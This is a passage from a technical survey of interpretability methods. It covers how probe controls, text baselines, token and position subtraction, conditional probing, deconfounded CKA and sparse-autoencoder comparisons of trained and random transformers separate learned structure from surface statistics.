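Hewitt and Liang found that their MLP probe often labelled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, while the linear probe correctly labelled it as singular. They suspect that the MLP combined a sign of plurality with a sign of being a name, and so made a distinction that ELMo had not made in that way. Pimentel and colleagues reply that a more accurate probe makes fewer errors overall and so is less likely to misread the model. The two probes' accuracies are 97.3% and 97.2%, too close for this example to settle the disagreement.

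The objection about memorisation is right if the question is how much the activations reveal about parts of speech, since word identity is then legitimate evidence. But the probe's ability to memorise matters a great deal if the question is what training contributed, because a probe can memorise plenty from the activations of a random network.

### Control functions

Pimentel and colleagues keep the real labels and simplify the input instead. A control function $c$ turns an activation $R$ into something less informative. In their experiments it recovers the word from the activation and replaces it with a fixed vector for that word, which discards the context. They call the difference in uncertainty about the label $T$ the gain:

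$$\mathcal{G} = H(T \mid c(R)) - H(T \mid R)$$

Pimentel and colleagues estimate the gain by training one set of probes on the fixed vectors and another on the activations, then subtracting the loss of the best activation probe from that of the best fixed-vector probe. The exact gain is never negative, but the estimate can be, as it was for Basque, if the activation probe falls further short of the best possible loss than the fixed-vector probe does. Conditional probing measures a quantity similar to the gain for a restricted family of probes.

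They did this for multilingual BERT in 11 languages, with two kinds of fixed vector. The first, fastText, is learned from a large body of text and uses parts of each word's spelling. The second, one-hot, only identifies the word. The table gives the remaining uncertainty about parts of speech, in bits, for three of the languages.

| Language | BERT | fastText | One-hot | Gain over fastText | Gain over one-hot |
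|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.41 |
| Korean | 0.33 | 0.60 | 1.15 | 0.27 | 0.82 |
| Turkish | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.88 | −0.13 | 0.52 |

On part-of-speech labels, BERT beat one-hot vectors in all 11 languages but beat fastText in only five. On labels for the grammatical relation between two words, which depend more on context, it beat fastText in every language, by up to 0.55 bits in English. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that parts of speech are not a very informative test of what contextual models encode.

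The choice of control function matters as much as the choice of null. Turkish expresses much of its grammar through suffixes, which fastText can pick up from the spelling, so subtracting the fastText score probably also subtracts things that BERT learned. Subtracting the score of one-hot vectors removes only the effect of word identity, but a gain over them need not come from training. Zhang and Bowman's untrained LSTM beat the most-frequent-tag baseline by 4 points on parts of speech and 14 on supertags because its states contain information about neighbouring words.

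### Word-level controls on larger models

More recently, Li and Subramani (2025) applied control tasks to 25 models of up to 8 billion parameters in *Model Internal Sleuthing*. Their probes predicted a word's inflection, such as plural or past tense, and its lexeme, the base form that "walk" and "walked" share. For inflection, linear probes were 90% to 100% accurate at nearly all depths in English, with selectivities of 40 to 60 points across models and languages. For lexemes, accuracy in early layers was 80% to 100%, but selectivity stayed close to zero.

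Li and Subramani take this to mean that surface correlations explain most of the early lexeme accuracy. The lexeme task would give a similar result whatever the model had learned, because a probe can solve both it and the control task by memorising words. "Walked" nearly always has the lexeme "walk", just as it always has the same control label. The inflection result is more informative, because thousands of words share a few inflections and the probe can learn what those words have in common. Some of the inflection selectivity may come from the tokenizer, because when a word is split into several pieces, the probe reads the last one, which may be a suffix such as "ed". Training evidently adds to it, since inflection selectivity rose quickly over the first few training checkpoints of the two models the researchers followed.

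Giving each word a random label does not test whether a probe has memorised pairs of words, as Zhang and Bowman suspected. For tasks where the probe predicts how likely a word is given the one or two words before it, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, instead give each pair or triple of words its own random label. They track 12 properties through the training of two Pythia models, using selectivity rather than raw accuracy.

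A probe can also memorise patterns tied to position rather than to words. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to separate successful from failed hidden states. Success rates differ by position, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate. Probes are scored by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure (0.5 is guessing). All 50 probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 on a Llama model and 0.263 on a Qwen model, so position alone does not explain their scores.

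*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which probes how many times a letter occurs in a word, keeps every word and token in the probe's training data out of its test data instead of using control tasks. Memorising labels therefore doesn't help the probe on the test data. This is a strong control for single words. In a random embedding table, the vector for an unseen word is unrelated to all the others, so a probe should do no better than chance on words that are single tokens. For words split into several tokens, the number of tokens could still help the probe, since words with more tokens tend to contain more letters.

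Shuffling the labels example by example is a much weaker check than a control task. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) does this for 13 models on a three-way task, and accuracy falls from 69–91% to about 33%, which is chance. With shuffled labels, the same word can have different labels in different examples, so the probe has no consistent rule to memorise. The result shows that the real labels are related to the activations, but a probe that had memorised words would also pass the test. Barez and colleagues describe a control task simply as random labels for inputs, which leaves out the requirement that every occurrence of a word type gets the same randomly assigned label.

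### Comparing probes with the text alone

Many recent studies probe whole questions or documents, where assigning one label to each word type makes little sense. The usual control is a classifier trained on the text alone, typically on TF-IDF features, which are word counts with less weight on words that occur in most texts. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) requires a probe to beat both always predicting the most common label and the best classifier of the question text before counting it as evidence of information inside the model.

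Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, report a case where the probe outperforms text classifiers. They sorted requests to an AI system into eight classes by whether each one needs outside information, needs processing such as arithmetic, and changes something in the world. They trained linear probes on 1,600 requests for each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and trained text classifiers on the same requests. One of the classifiers used sentence embeddings from E5, a separate neural network.

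They also built a test set of 220 requests with misleading wording. One request states that a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 USB-C cables, and asks how many it lists. The title makes it seem necessary to look up live stock levels, but the request already contains the answer. The table gives the percentage of requests for which all three answers were right.

| Classifier | Main test | Misleading wording |
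|---|---|---|
| Bag of words (single words and pairs) | 83.3 | 38.6 |
| Words and character strings | 86.0 | 35.9 |
| E5 sentence embeddings | 84.1 | 37.3 |
| Probes on the four models | 92.5–94.8 | 58.2–62.3 |

On the main test, the best text classifier scores within 9 points of every probe. When the requests are worded misleadingly, the gap grows to 20 to 24 points, which is good evidence that the probes use more than the cues available to these classifiers. But the probes also lose over 30 points on these requests, so they probably rely on such cues to some extent. Choo and colleagues used language models to generate and screen the misleading requests, and describe the set as a targeted stress test.

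Raimondi and Gabbrielli (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing*, found a larger gap between probes and a word-based classifier on an ordinary test. They probed four models for the level of exam-style questions on Bloom's taxonomy, a six-step scale from remembering facts to creating something new. Words such as "define" and "justify" indicate many of the levels, and a TF-IDF classifier reached 73% accuracy. The probes reached about 90%, compared with 16.7% for guessing. In one model they reached this accuracy by the second layer, so the information they use beyond word frequencies may be fairly simple, such as short phrases or the similarity between words.

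Text baselines built on word counts miss similarity between words, which trained embeddings capture. A probe can therefore beat such a baseline without any help from the later layers. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) checks for this in ten-way emotion classification. A TF-IDF classifier scored 54.6%, a probe on the token embeddings scored 54.5%, and a probe on layer 11 scored 63.6%. The trained embeddings thus gave no advantage over word counts, and the layers after them added about 9 points.

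A simple text classifier can also outperform a probe. Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, probed 22 models for how well evidence supports a medical claim, on a four-level scale. The probes' median AUROC was 71.8 out of 100, compared with 44.8 for shuffled labels. A TF-IDF classifier reached 78.9, and adding the activations to its score didn't help for any of the 22 models. Claims with different grades mostly came from different sources with different writing styles, so the classifier could predict the grade from the words. The activations contain information about the grade, but on this evidence, nothing that a simple classifier couldn't get from the text.

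The text baseline is harder to beat for some properties than for others. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.98 for TF-IDF classifiers on toxic language and on jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safety training. Slurs and stock phrases identify most cases, so a probe has little room to do better. Sentiment depends more on how words combine, as in "not bad". In *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026), probes for different operations in a model's written reasoning beat the best text classifier overall in all three models. However, the text classifier was slightly better at detecting the operation of breaking a problem into parts, because the wording there is stereotyped.

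The number of labels also affects the comparison. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, the TF-IDF classifier for toxic language scored 0.904 with about 5,000 labelled texts and 0.836 with 500. Giving the text baseline fewer labels than the probe would therefore make the model look better than it is. If both have the same small number of labels, the probe's lead may mostly reflect how few labels it needs to learn from trained activations. This advantage is a real effect of training, as in Zhang and Bowman's experiment, but it does not show that the text lacks the information.

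A probe can beat a text baseline by recognising where a text came from. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) trained probes to predict language learners' proficiency from their essays, which came from nine collections in seven languages. Their baseline used only essay length, average sentence length and average word length. When the test essays came from the same collections as the training essays, the probes beat the baseline by an average of 0.141 on an agreement score where 1 is perfect. When a whole collection was held out for testing, the lead shrank to 0.043. The collections differ in language, topic and typical proficiency, and the baseline's length measures capture little of this. A baseline that used the words could probably have recognised the collections too, which might have removed much of the probes'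 original lead without a new test set.

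## Removing token identity, n-grams and position before the analysis

A researcher can estimate the part of each activation that comes from token identity and position, subtract it, and analyse what is left. This changes the activations, unlike comparing a probe with a text classifier.

### The additive decomposition

Let $h$ be the activation of token $v$ at position $t$ in some context. The additive decomposition is

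$$h = \mu + a_v + b_t + r$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of all activations. The token effect $a_v$ is how far activations at token $v$ lie from that mean on average, and the position effect $b_t$ is the same for position $t$. The remainder $r$ contains everything that depends on the context, and anything specific to a combination of token and position.

The researcher uses one set of documents to estimate the effects of token identity, n-grams and position, then subtracts these effects from the activations of other documents. The remainders can then replace the original activations as input to a probe, a clustering algorithm or a comparison between networks.

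The table works through one coordinate of eight invented activations.

| Token | Position | Context | Activation | Token effect | Position effect | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| love | 1 | noun | 16 | +3 | +1 | +2 |
| love | 1 | verb | 12 | +3 | +1 | −2 |
| love | 2 | noun | 14 | +3 | −1 | +2 |
| love | 2 | verb | 10 | +3 | −1 | −2 |
| dog | 1 | formal text | 9 | −3 | +1 | +1 |
| dog | 1 | informal text | 7 | −3 | +1 | −1 |
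| dog | 2 | formal text | 7 | −3 | −1 | +1 |
| dog | 2 | informal text | 5 | −3 | −1 | −1 |

The overall mean is 10. Activations at "love" average 13, so the effect of that token is +3. Activations at position 1 average 11, so the effect of that position is +1. The squared distances from the mean add up to 100. Token effects account for 72 of that total, position effects for 8, and the remainders for 20.

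Partial $R^2$ measures how much of the variance left over by a baseline a further variable explains:

$$R^2_{\text{partial}} = \frac{R^2_{\text{full}} - R^2_{\text{base}}}{1 - R^2_{\text{base}}}$$

In the table, token and position together have an $R^2$ of 0.80. Adding a variable for whether "love" is a noun or a verb raises this to 0.96. The variable therefore explains a further 16% of the total variance in the activations, which is 80% of the variance that token and position leave unexplained (partial $R^2$ = 0.16/0.20 = 0.80). The same formula works for a probe that predicts a numerical label, with word identity as the baseline and the activations as the added variables.

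Simple averages give the right effects here because each token occurs equally often at each position. Suppose instead that "love" occurs three times at position 1 and once at position 2, that "dog" occurs once at position 1 and three times at position 2, and that context has no effect, so the true remainders are all zero. The averages now give token effects of ±3.5 and position effects of ±2.5, because each average includes part of the other effect. Subtracting both leaves remainders of −2 and 1 for "love" at positions 1 and 2, and −1 and 2 for "dog". A regression that fits all the effects at once recovers the true token effects of ±3 and position effects of ±1, and leaves remainders of zero. Regression is safer for real text, where sentences tend to start with certain words.

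### How large the effects are

Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, applied a similar split to several trained models. They subtracted the average activation at each position and the average over each text sequence, so their "context" effect mostly reflects the topic, and token effects stay in the remainder. To measure the size of the position effects, they divided the largest singular value of the matrix of position effects by that of the matrix of centred activations. On web text, this ratio averaged 0.84 over the layers of GPT-2 and 0.78 for BERT, but only 0.30 for BLOOM and 0.14 for Llama 2. GPT-2 and BERT add a position vector to each embedding and the other two do not, which probably explains most of the difference. (The position effects also trace smooth curves, whose origin is a separate question.)

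A single position can account for a large part of the variation. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that one principal component held 96.7% of the variance in a sample of 9,811 tokens in GPT-2. Leaving out the first position of each sequence, at most 128 of those tokens, reduced the figure to 3.9%. In Pythia-160M, the same change reduced it only from 92.4% to 88.2%, so subtracting position effects would probably not remove the dominant component there. Checking the variance of the remainders before clustering them is worthwhile because one such component can determine the result.

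In *Everyone Was Right*, Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured token effects in six language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. They used English words that occur in two grammatical classes, such as "walk", which can be a noun or a verb. Because a few dimensions of a transformer's activations have extreme values, they first divided each dimension by its standard deviation. The word itself then accounted for 19% to 38% of the variance in activations, and the specific context for 56% to 72%. Grammatical class and the combination of word and class accounted for the rest.

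Most of the variance in these models' activations remains after subtracting word effects, but a small share of the variance can determine a probe's score. If 20% of the variance identifies the word, and the word nearly determines the label, a probe can score very well using that 20% alone.

The token effect, estimated by averaging a token's activations over many contexts, also includes the influence of the words that usually come before the token. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, compared this average with the token's activation when the model processes it after only a start-of-text marker. With the overall mean removed, the average cosine between the two was 0.80 in GPT-2, 0.69 in Gemma-2 and 0.52 in Qwen-3-14B. Subtracting the average over contexts therefore removes some typical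 context along with the token's identity, whereas subtracting the activation of the isolated token would leave that context in.

### Conditional probing

Conditional probing leaves the activations intact and gives the probe the baseline as an extra input. Hewitt and colleagues train one probe on the baseline $B$ joined to the activation $\phi$, and another on $B$ joined to a vector of zeros, so that both probes have inputs of the same size. The result is

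$$\text{Perf}([B;\phi]) - \text{Perf}([B;\mathbf{0}])$$

where Perf is the probe's performance. If Perf is the negative of the probe's loss, this estimates the usable information that the activation adds to the baseline. The true value is never negative, but an estimate from limited data can be.

The more common method subtracts the score of a probe on $B$ from the score of a separate probe on $\phi$. In terms of the remaining uncertainty $H_{\mathcal{V}}$, the two methods differ by

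$$\big[H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B,\phi)\big] - \big[H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \phi)\big] = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \phi) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B,\phi)$$

The right-hand side is what the baseline would add to the activation. Subtracting separate scores therefore penalizes a layer for any word information that the probe can no longer read from it.

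Hewitt and Liang left open whether ELMo's first layer represents parts of speech better than its second or only makes words easier to identify. Hewitt and colleagues tested this with linear probes for five properties, using ELMo's non-contextual word vectors as the baseline. The table gives the results in bits.

| Property | Separate scores: layer 1 | Separate scores: layer 2 | Conditional: layer 1 | Conditional: layer 2 |
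|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (17 tags) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Part of speech (finer tags) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Grammatical relation | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Named entities | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

For the 17 tags, the first layer's lead shrinks from 0.04 to 0.02 bits after conditioning, so about half of it came from information that the word vectors already contained. For grammatical relations, which depend more on the rest of the sentence, the lead shrinks only from 0.18 to 0.13 bits. In theory, the conditional figure is never the lower of the two. For sentiment in the first layer it is lower by 0.01 bits, which must be estimation error, so differences of that size mean little.

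In RoBERTa, a 12-layer transformer, subtracting separate scores suggests that part-of-speech information declines in the later layers. Conditional probing shows that the information already in the embeddings declines, while the information that context adds persists much deeper into the network. Conditioning also reduces the differences between layers for grammatical relations, but it does not change the pattern for named entities or sentiment.

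Subtracting token effects and conditioning on tokens give the same answer in one common case, when the label is a number, the probe is a least-squares regression, the baseline has one indicator variable per token, and the researcher uses the same data throughout. The remainders are then uncorrelated with the indicators, so the variance the remainders explain adds to the variance the tokens explain. The $R^2$ of a probe on the remainders is therefore exactly $R^2_{\text{full}} - R^2_{\text{base}}$.

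With other probes, conditional probing and probing the remainders can give different results. A layer might indicate only whether a word has its usual part of speech or its less usual one. This is of little use on its own, because the less usual tag is "verb" for some words and "noun" for others. A nonlinear probe that also receives the word can predict the tag, so conditional probing would detect the layer's contribution, but a probe on the remainders might not.

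Conditioning removes only the information that the probe can extract from the baseline. A linear probe on a few hundred embedding dimensions cannot learn an arbitrary label for each of tens of thousands of words. If a later layer makes some of those words easier to classify, it will appear to add information under conditional probing, even if it did not use the context. Using an indicator variable for each token prevents this, but fitting the probe then requires many more labelled examples.

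### Rare tokens and n-grams

If a token occurs once in the data, its average is that single activation, and subtracting the average leaves a remainder of zero. If it occurs twice, the two remainders are exact opposites. In general, if the contexts are independent, any two remainders of a token with $n$ occurrences have a correlation of $-1/(n-1)$. A probe tested on such data could score too high or too low for reasons unrelated to the network.

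Estimating the effects on separate documents avoids this problem but creates a smaller one. An average over $n$ occurrences contains some error, and the researcher subtracts the same error from every new occurrence of the token. The new remainders therefore correlate with each other at $1/(n+1)$, which is 0.09 for a token with 10 occurrences in the first set of documents. Unrelated vectors spread evenly over 768 dimensions have cosines of around ±0.036, so a probe could still recognise the token. The correlation falls below 0.036 at about 27 occurrences.

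The error also makes small effects look large. If the activations at a token have total variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared length of the estimated effect is $|a_v|^2 + \sigma^2/n$, which is positive even if the token has no effect. Houghton and colleagues avoid this by estimating each effect separately on two halves of the data and taking the dot product of the two estimates. Because the errors in the two halves are independent, the expected dot product is $|a_v|^2$. They also use only words with at least ten occurrences in each class. Adler and colleagues limit most of their analysis to the 1,000 most common tokens, which cover 64% to 68% of the positions in their text. The remaining positions stay uncorrected.

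The problem is much worse for n-grams. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, there are about 2.5 billion possible bigrams and 127 trillion possible trigrams. Most never occur in a given sample, and many of the others occur once. The usual remedy is back-off: the researcher uses the average for a bigram if it is common enough, and otherwise the average for the single token. A smoother version combines the two:

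$$\hat a_{uv} = \frac{n}{n+k}\,\bar d_{uv} + \frac{k}{n+k}\,\hat a_v$$

Here $\bar d_{uv}$ is the average distance from the overall mean at token $v$ when $u$ comes before it, $n$ is the number of times this bigram occurs, and $k$ is a constant the researcher chooses. With $k = 10$, the bigram's own average has a weight of 9% if the bigram occurs once and 90% if it occurs 90 times. The single-token estimate has the remaining weight.

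Back-off removes more from common bigrams than from rare ones, so the remainders of rare bigrams tend to be longer. A nonlinear probe or a clustering algorithm could use this difference in length to separate common bigrams from rare ones, even though the researcher meant to remove the effect of frequency.

### What the subtraction misses

Subtracting token effects gives every token an average remainder of zero. With perfect estimates, a linear probe can then do no better at identifying tokens than always guessing the most common one. Nonlinear probes may still identify them. In the worked table, the remainders are ±2 for "love" and ±1 for "dog". Both average zero, but their squares are 4 and 1, so a probe that can compute squares identifies the word every time. A control task on the remainders is a useful check for leftover word identity, because a probe needs access to word identity to learn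 random labels for words.

The decomposition also assumes that token and position effects add up, which fails even in an untrained network. An example is the hidden unit $\text{ReLU}(a+b)$, where $a$ is 1 for one token and −1 for another, and $b$ is 1 for one position and −1 for another. Its value is 2 if both are 1 and 0 in the other three cases. The token effects, the position effects and the remainders are all ±0.5. A third of the variance is therefore left over, and it can't be a context effect because the unit receives no context.

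Houghton and colleagues observed something similar in small networks trained on an artificial language. In some versions of the language, the effects of word and class on the next token added up, with no effect specific to any combination. ReLU networks still had a detectable combination effect in 45% of runs, compared with the 5% expected by chance. The effect was small, with a median of 0.6% of the word and class structure in the widest networks. In the language models, combinations of word and part of speech reached 10% to 24% of the corresponding structure in the deepest layers.

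A combination effect can also be something the network learned. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) trained small transformers on sequences of symbols and split the activations into an overall mean, an effect of the task and an effect of the current symbol. In one experiment, each sequence came from one of three biased dice, so the current symbol had no influence on the next. The combination of task and symbol never accounted for more than 1.3% of the variance between combinations. In another experiment, each task had its own table of probabilities for moving from one symbol to the next. The combination's share stayed below 2% in the first three layers but rose to 12.5%, 42% and 51% in the last three. To predict the next symbol, the network has to find the current symbol's row in the current task's table, and the late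 layers presumably reflect the result of this step.

Finding structure in the remainder is therefore not enough to show that training produced it. Houghton and colleagues trained linear probes on Pythia-1.4B activations to tell a word's noun uses from its verb uses. They fitted a separate probe for each word, so word identity could not help, and removed the direction that separates nouns from verbs in general. The probes were still 94% accurate, compared with 50% after shuffling the labels within each word. This is good evidence that the activations distinguish the two uses in a way that depends on the word. However, "walk" often follows "a" as a noun and "to" as a verb, and untrained networks also keep some information about nearby words, so an untrained network might score well above 50% on the same test.

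### What the subtraction removes by mistake

Suppose that word identity alone explains 40% of the variance in some label, the activations alone explain 45%, and both together explain 50%. The activations add 10 points to the words, and the words add 5 points to the activations. Either one can explain the other 35 points. Conditional probing measures what the activations add to the words, which is 10 points, while an ordinary probe measures what the activations explain alone, which is 45. If the word "dreadful" occurs only in bad reviews, no analysis of those reviews can determine whether a probe used the word or a learned representation of sentiment that is always active at that word.

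Subtracting token effects, like using Dooms and Wilhelm's lookup table, also removes whatever a network has learned about a token regardless of context. Adler and colleagues give an example of how much a network can learn without using word order. For each attention head, they calculated the average attention from one token to another and the average vector that each token supplies. They used these averages to predict the head's output from the tokens in the context, ignoring their order. They then replaced the real outputs with the predictions at checkpoints throughout the training of three Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. The replacement covered the 1,000 most common tokens, which fill about 65% of positions.

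Up to about step 100, the replacement changed the models' loss by only a few thousandths of a nat (a nat is about 1.44 bits), while training reduced the loss by more than three nats. Someone who subtracted the predictions and studied only what was left would miss nearly all of this learning. The effect of the replacement began to grow at around step 128, and rose sharply as the models learned to copy patterns from earlier in the text.

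Subtracting these predictions could also remove the average of earlier tokens, which attention computes even in a random network and which token effects miss. What remains is closer to what the network does with word order. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (Gibson, 2025) separates the positional part of attention from the part that depends on content to find first-layer neurons that respond to the surrounding text.

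Changing the text avoids having to estimate any effects. In *Language models and brains align due to more than next-word prediction*, Merlin and Toneva (2022) scrambled the words in each 20-word passage before giving it to GPT-2 models. Both versions contain the same words, so a difference between their scores cannot come from the words alone. But scrambling also makes the next word harder to predict, so they needed a second comparison to control for that. Scrambled text is also unlike the training text, so part of the difference may arise because the model processes unfamiliar input badly.

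### Removing input similarity when comparing networks

Researchers often compare two networks by running both on the same inputs. For each network, they compute a table $K$ of similarities between its activations for every pair of inputs. A measure such as centered kernel alignment (CKA) then scores how well the two tables agree, from 0 to 1. Two random networks can score very highly because both roughly preserve the similarities between the inputs themselves.

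Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, correct for this by subtracting the table of similarities between the raw inputs, $K^0$:

$$dK = K - \hat\alpha K^0, \qquad \hat\alpha = \frac{\langle K^0, K\rangle}{\langle K^0, K^0\rangle}$$

The angle brackets mean multiplying the two tables entry by entry and summing the results, so $\hat\alpha$ is an ordinary regression coefficient. In a demonstration with 20 images, they compared the first layers of two image classifiers, one a further-trained version of the other. They also compared two networks that they had randomised by adding large amounts of noise to trained weights. Before the correction, the random pair had a CKA of 0.99 and the trained pair 0.95. After it, the scores were 0.43 and 0.72, so the trained pair scored higher, as expected. The random pair's 0.43 suggests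 that some effect of the inputs remained.

In a larger test, Cui and colleagues checked whether networks trained on two different sets of photographs were significantly more similar to each other than random networks were. At the fourth of eight blocks, ordinary CKA detected this in either none or 28% of the 50 trained pairs, depending on how they randomised the comparison networks. The corrected score detected it in all 50. From the fifth block on, neither score detected it in more than 4% of pairs. The two sets contain different kinds of objects, so the later blocks may really differ, but they also suspect that the effect of the inputs is no longer additive at that depth. Subtracting the similarities in the previous layer instead of the input improved detection in the deep blocks. They do not recommend this in general, because it discards what all the earlier layers contributed and leaves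 only the change made by the layer being compared.

*Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (2026) proves that the correction also fails for inputs with certain symmetries. Suppose a second network rotates each picture by 90 degrees and then does exactly what the first network does, and the set of pictures includes every picture in all four orientations. Rotating two pictures together does not change the similarity between them, so $K^0$ is unaffected and $\hat\alpha$ is the same for both networks. The correction therefore subtracts the same table from both networks' similarity tables, which leaves any difference between them unchanged.

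## Do sparse autoencoders tell trained from untrained transformers?

Researchers can subtract something from activations only if they know in advance what it is, and sparse autoencoders don't come with a list of what to subtract. Researchers therefore usually measure how much the latents depend on training by fitting another autoencoder to a network with random weights and comparing the two. Several groups have done this since 2023. Some found a large difference between trained and random networks and others found almost none, largely because they scored the latents differently.

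### A one-layer transformer with shuffled weights

Bricken and colleagues concluded that training creates richer structure than the distribution of tokens does. They based this mainly on reading through the latents of their one-layer transformer and its copy with shuffled weights. The scores in their appendix support the conclusion less clearly.

Anthropic's language model Claude read passages in which a latent was active, wrote an explanation of the latent, and used that explanation to predict the latent's activity on about 540 other tokens. The main score was the rank correlation between predicted and actual activity. The random network's latents had a higher median score than the trained network's.

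Two other measures favoured the trained network. In the first, Claude used the explanation of a latent to judge which words on a list the latent makes more likely to come next. The latent did promote half of the words, so guessing would be 50% accurate. Median accuracy was 74% for the trained network and 50% for the random one. In the second, a member of the team scored latents by hand, on a scale with a maximum of 14, without knowing which network they came from.

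Much of this result follows directly from shuffling the weights. Random output weights cannot connect a latent to sensible next words, so the random network was bound to score about 50% on the first measure. The manual scale also gives up to 3 of its 14 points for sensible effects on the output, which the random network's latents could not earn. Both results show that training links a latent's activity to its effects, but they provide little evidence about whether training makes the activity itself more interesting.

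The better evidence comes from splitting the latents into two groups. Bricken and colleagues called a latent "single token" if the same token had the largest activation in all 20 of its top examples. The random network had more of these than the trained network, and even their weak activations were on the same token, which made them trivial to explain. Among the other latents, those from the trained network scored higher on the automated measure, while those from the random network scored about the same as individual neurons. The neurons were mostly uninterpretable, with a median score of 0 on the manual scale.

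Heap and colleagues cite this experiment as an example of auto-interpretability scores distinguishing effectively between trained and random transformers. The scores did so for latents that respond to more than one token, but over all latents the median score was higher for random transformers than for trained ones.

### Chess and Othello

*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) avoids written explanations by using two small language models, one trained on 16 million chess games and the other on 20 million Othello games. The models were given only lists of moves, but the moves determine the board position, so the researchers could list in advance the properties a good latent might track, such as a knight on f3. There are 768 such properties in chess and 128 in Othello, one for each combination of piece and square.

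They scored the latents in two ways. Coverage takes the latent that best detects each property and averages over the set $G$ of properties:

$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} \max_i F_1(f_i; g)$$

$F_1$ is high only if latent $f_i$ is active in most positions where property $g$ holds and in few others. Board reconstruction, a stricter measure, uses only latents that correctly indicated a property at least 95% of the time on 1,000 games, and tests how well they recover the board in another 1,000. The table gives the best scores after the sixth of eight layers.

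| Game and score | Autoencoder, random weights | Autoencoder, trained model | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, coverage | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Chess, reconstruction | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Othello, coverage | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Othello, reconstruction | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

Even the 0.27 for Othello probably doesn't reflect board knowledge. If a property holds in a share $p$ of positions, a latent that is always on has an $F_1$ of $2p/(1+p)$. Over a full game of Othello, the average square holds a disc of a given colour about a quarter of the time, so such a latent would score roughly 0.4. In chess, where most of the 768 properties are rare, it would score about 0.06. The 95% requirement makes the reconstruction score harder to inflate, and the random networks score almost zero on it.

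A sparse autoencoder can separate trained from random networks very clearly, but Heap and colleagues suggest that board games are a special case. In language, a rare word such as "serendipitous" is also a meaningful concept, so sparse structure in the text already corresponds to meaning. A useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare in the same way, and no single move in the transcript corresponds to it.

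That may be right, but the scoring also differs. Karvonen and colleagues fixed their list of concepts before looking at any latents, and chose concepts that can't be determined from the current token. Many latents in their trained models tracked surface properties, such as the presence of certain tokens, and these didn't count toward the score. Auto-interpretability scoring gives full credit to any pattern a language model can describe. If the list had included properties such as "the last move was e4", the random networks would probably have scored much better.

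Raw dimensions of language models show a similar contrast. *The Signs Were Always There* also searched, without predefined categories, for dimensions that fire on words with related meanings. In three random models, 600 attempts produced one candidate, which the paper rejected as incoherent because it fired on words such as "widely", "itched", "installed", "EqualTo" and "adding". A single-token latent would have little chance of passing this test.

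### Pythia models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters

Heap and colleagues used ordinary text to test the scores that most researchers rely on. They trained autoencoders on the residual streams of five Pythia models, at every layer of the small models and every fourth layer of the largest. For each model, they used the trained version, three randomised versions (the step-0 weights, a matched redraw of all the weights, and a redraw that kept the trained embeddings), and their control with fresh noise for every token.

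They used TopK autoencoders, which keep only the $k = 32$ most active latents for each token and set the rest to zero. Each autoencoder had 64 latents per activation dimension, or 32,768 latents for the smallest model and 262,144 for the largest. They trained them on 100 million tokens of web text.

The researchers drew 100 latents at random from each autoencoder. The 70-billion-parameter language model Llama 3.1 wrote an explanation for each latent, then did the fuzzing task, which is to spot wrongly marked tokens. They measured its performance by AUROC, where random guessing scores 0.5.

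In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the curves for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The scores were also similar in most of the smaller models, although in the smallest the randomised versions did somewhat worse. An alternative task, in which Llama picked out the passages where a latent was active, gave much the same results.

The experiment sampled only 100 latents per autoencoder, so it could easily miss a moderate difference in the mix of latents. If half of the latents in each network were of a given kind, the difference between two such samples would have a standard error of about 7 percentage points. The researchers repeated the experiment with five random seeds only for the smallest model. But the similarity recurs across models and layers, and training the autoencoders on ten times as much text gave similar results for the two models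 where they tried it.

Measures of reconstruction did no better. These compare the original activation with the autoencoder's version of it, for instance by cosine similarity or the share of variance explained. The random networks were again generally closer to the trained one than to the control. This is less surprising, since autoencoders are trained to reconstruct activations whatever they contain.

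### Why loss recovered does not help

One common measure does refer to what the network is for. Loss recovered puts the autoencoder's reconstruction in place of the real activation and checks how well the language model still predicts the next token:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H_{\text{zero}} - H_{\text{SAE}}}{H_{\text{zero}} - H_{\text{original}}}$$

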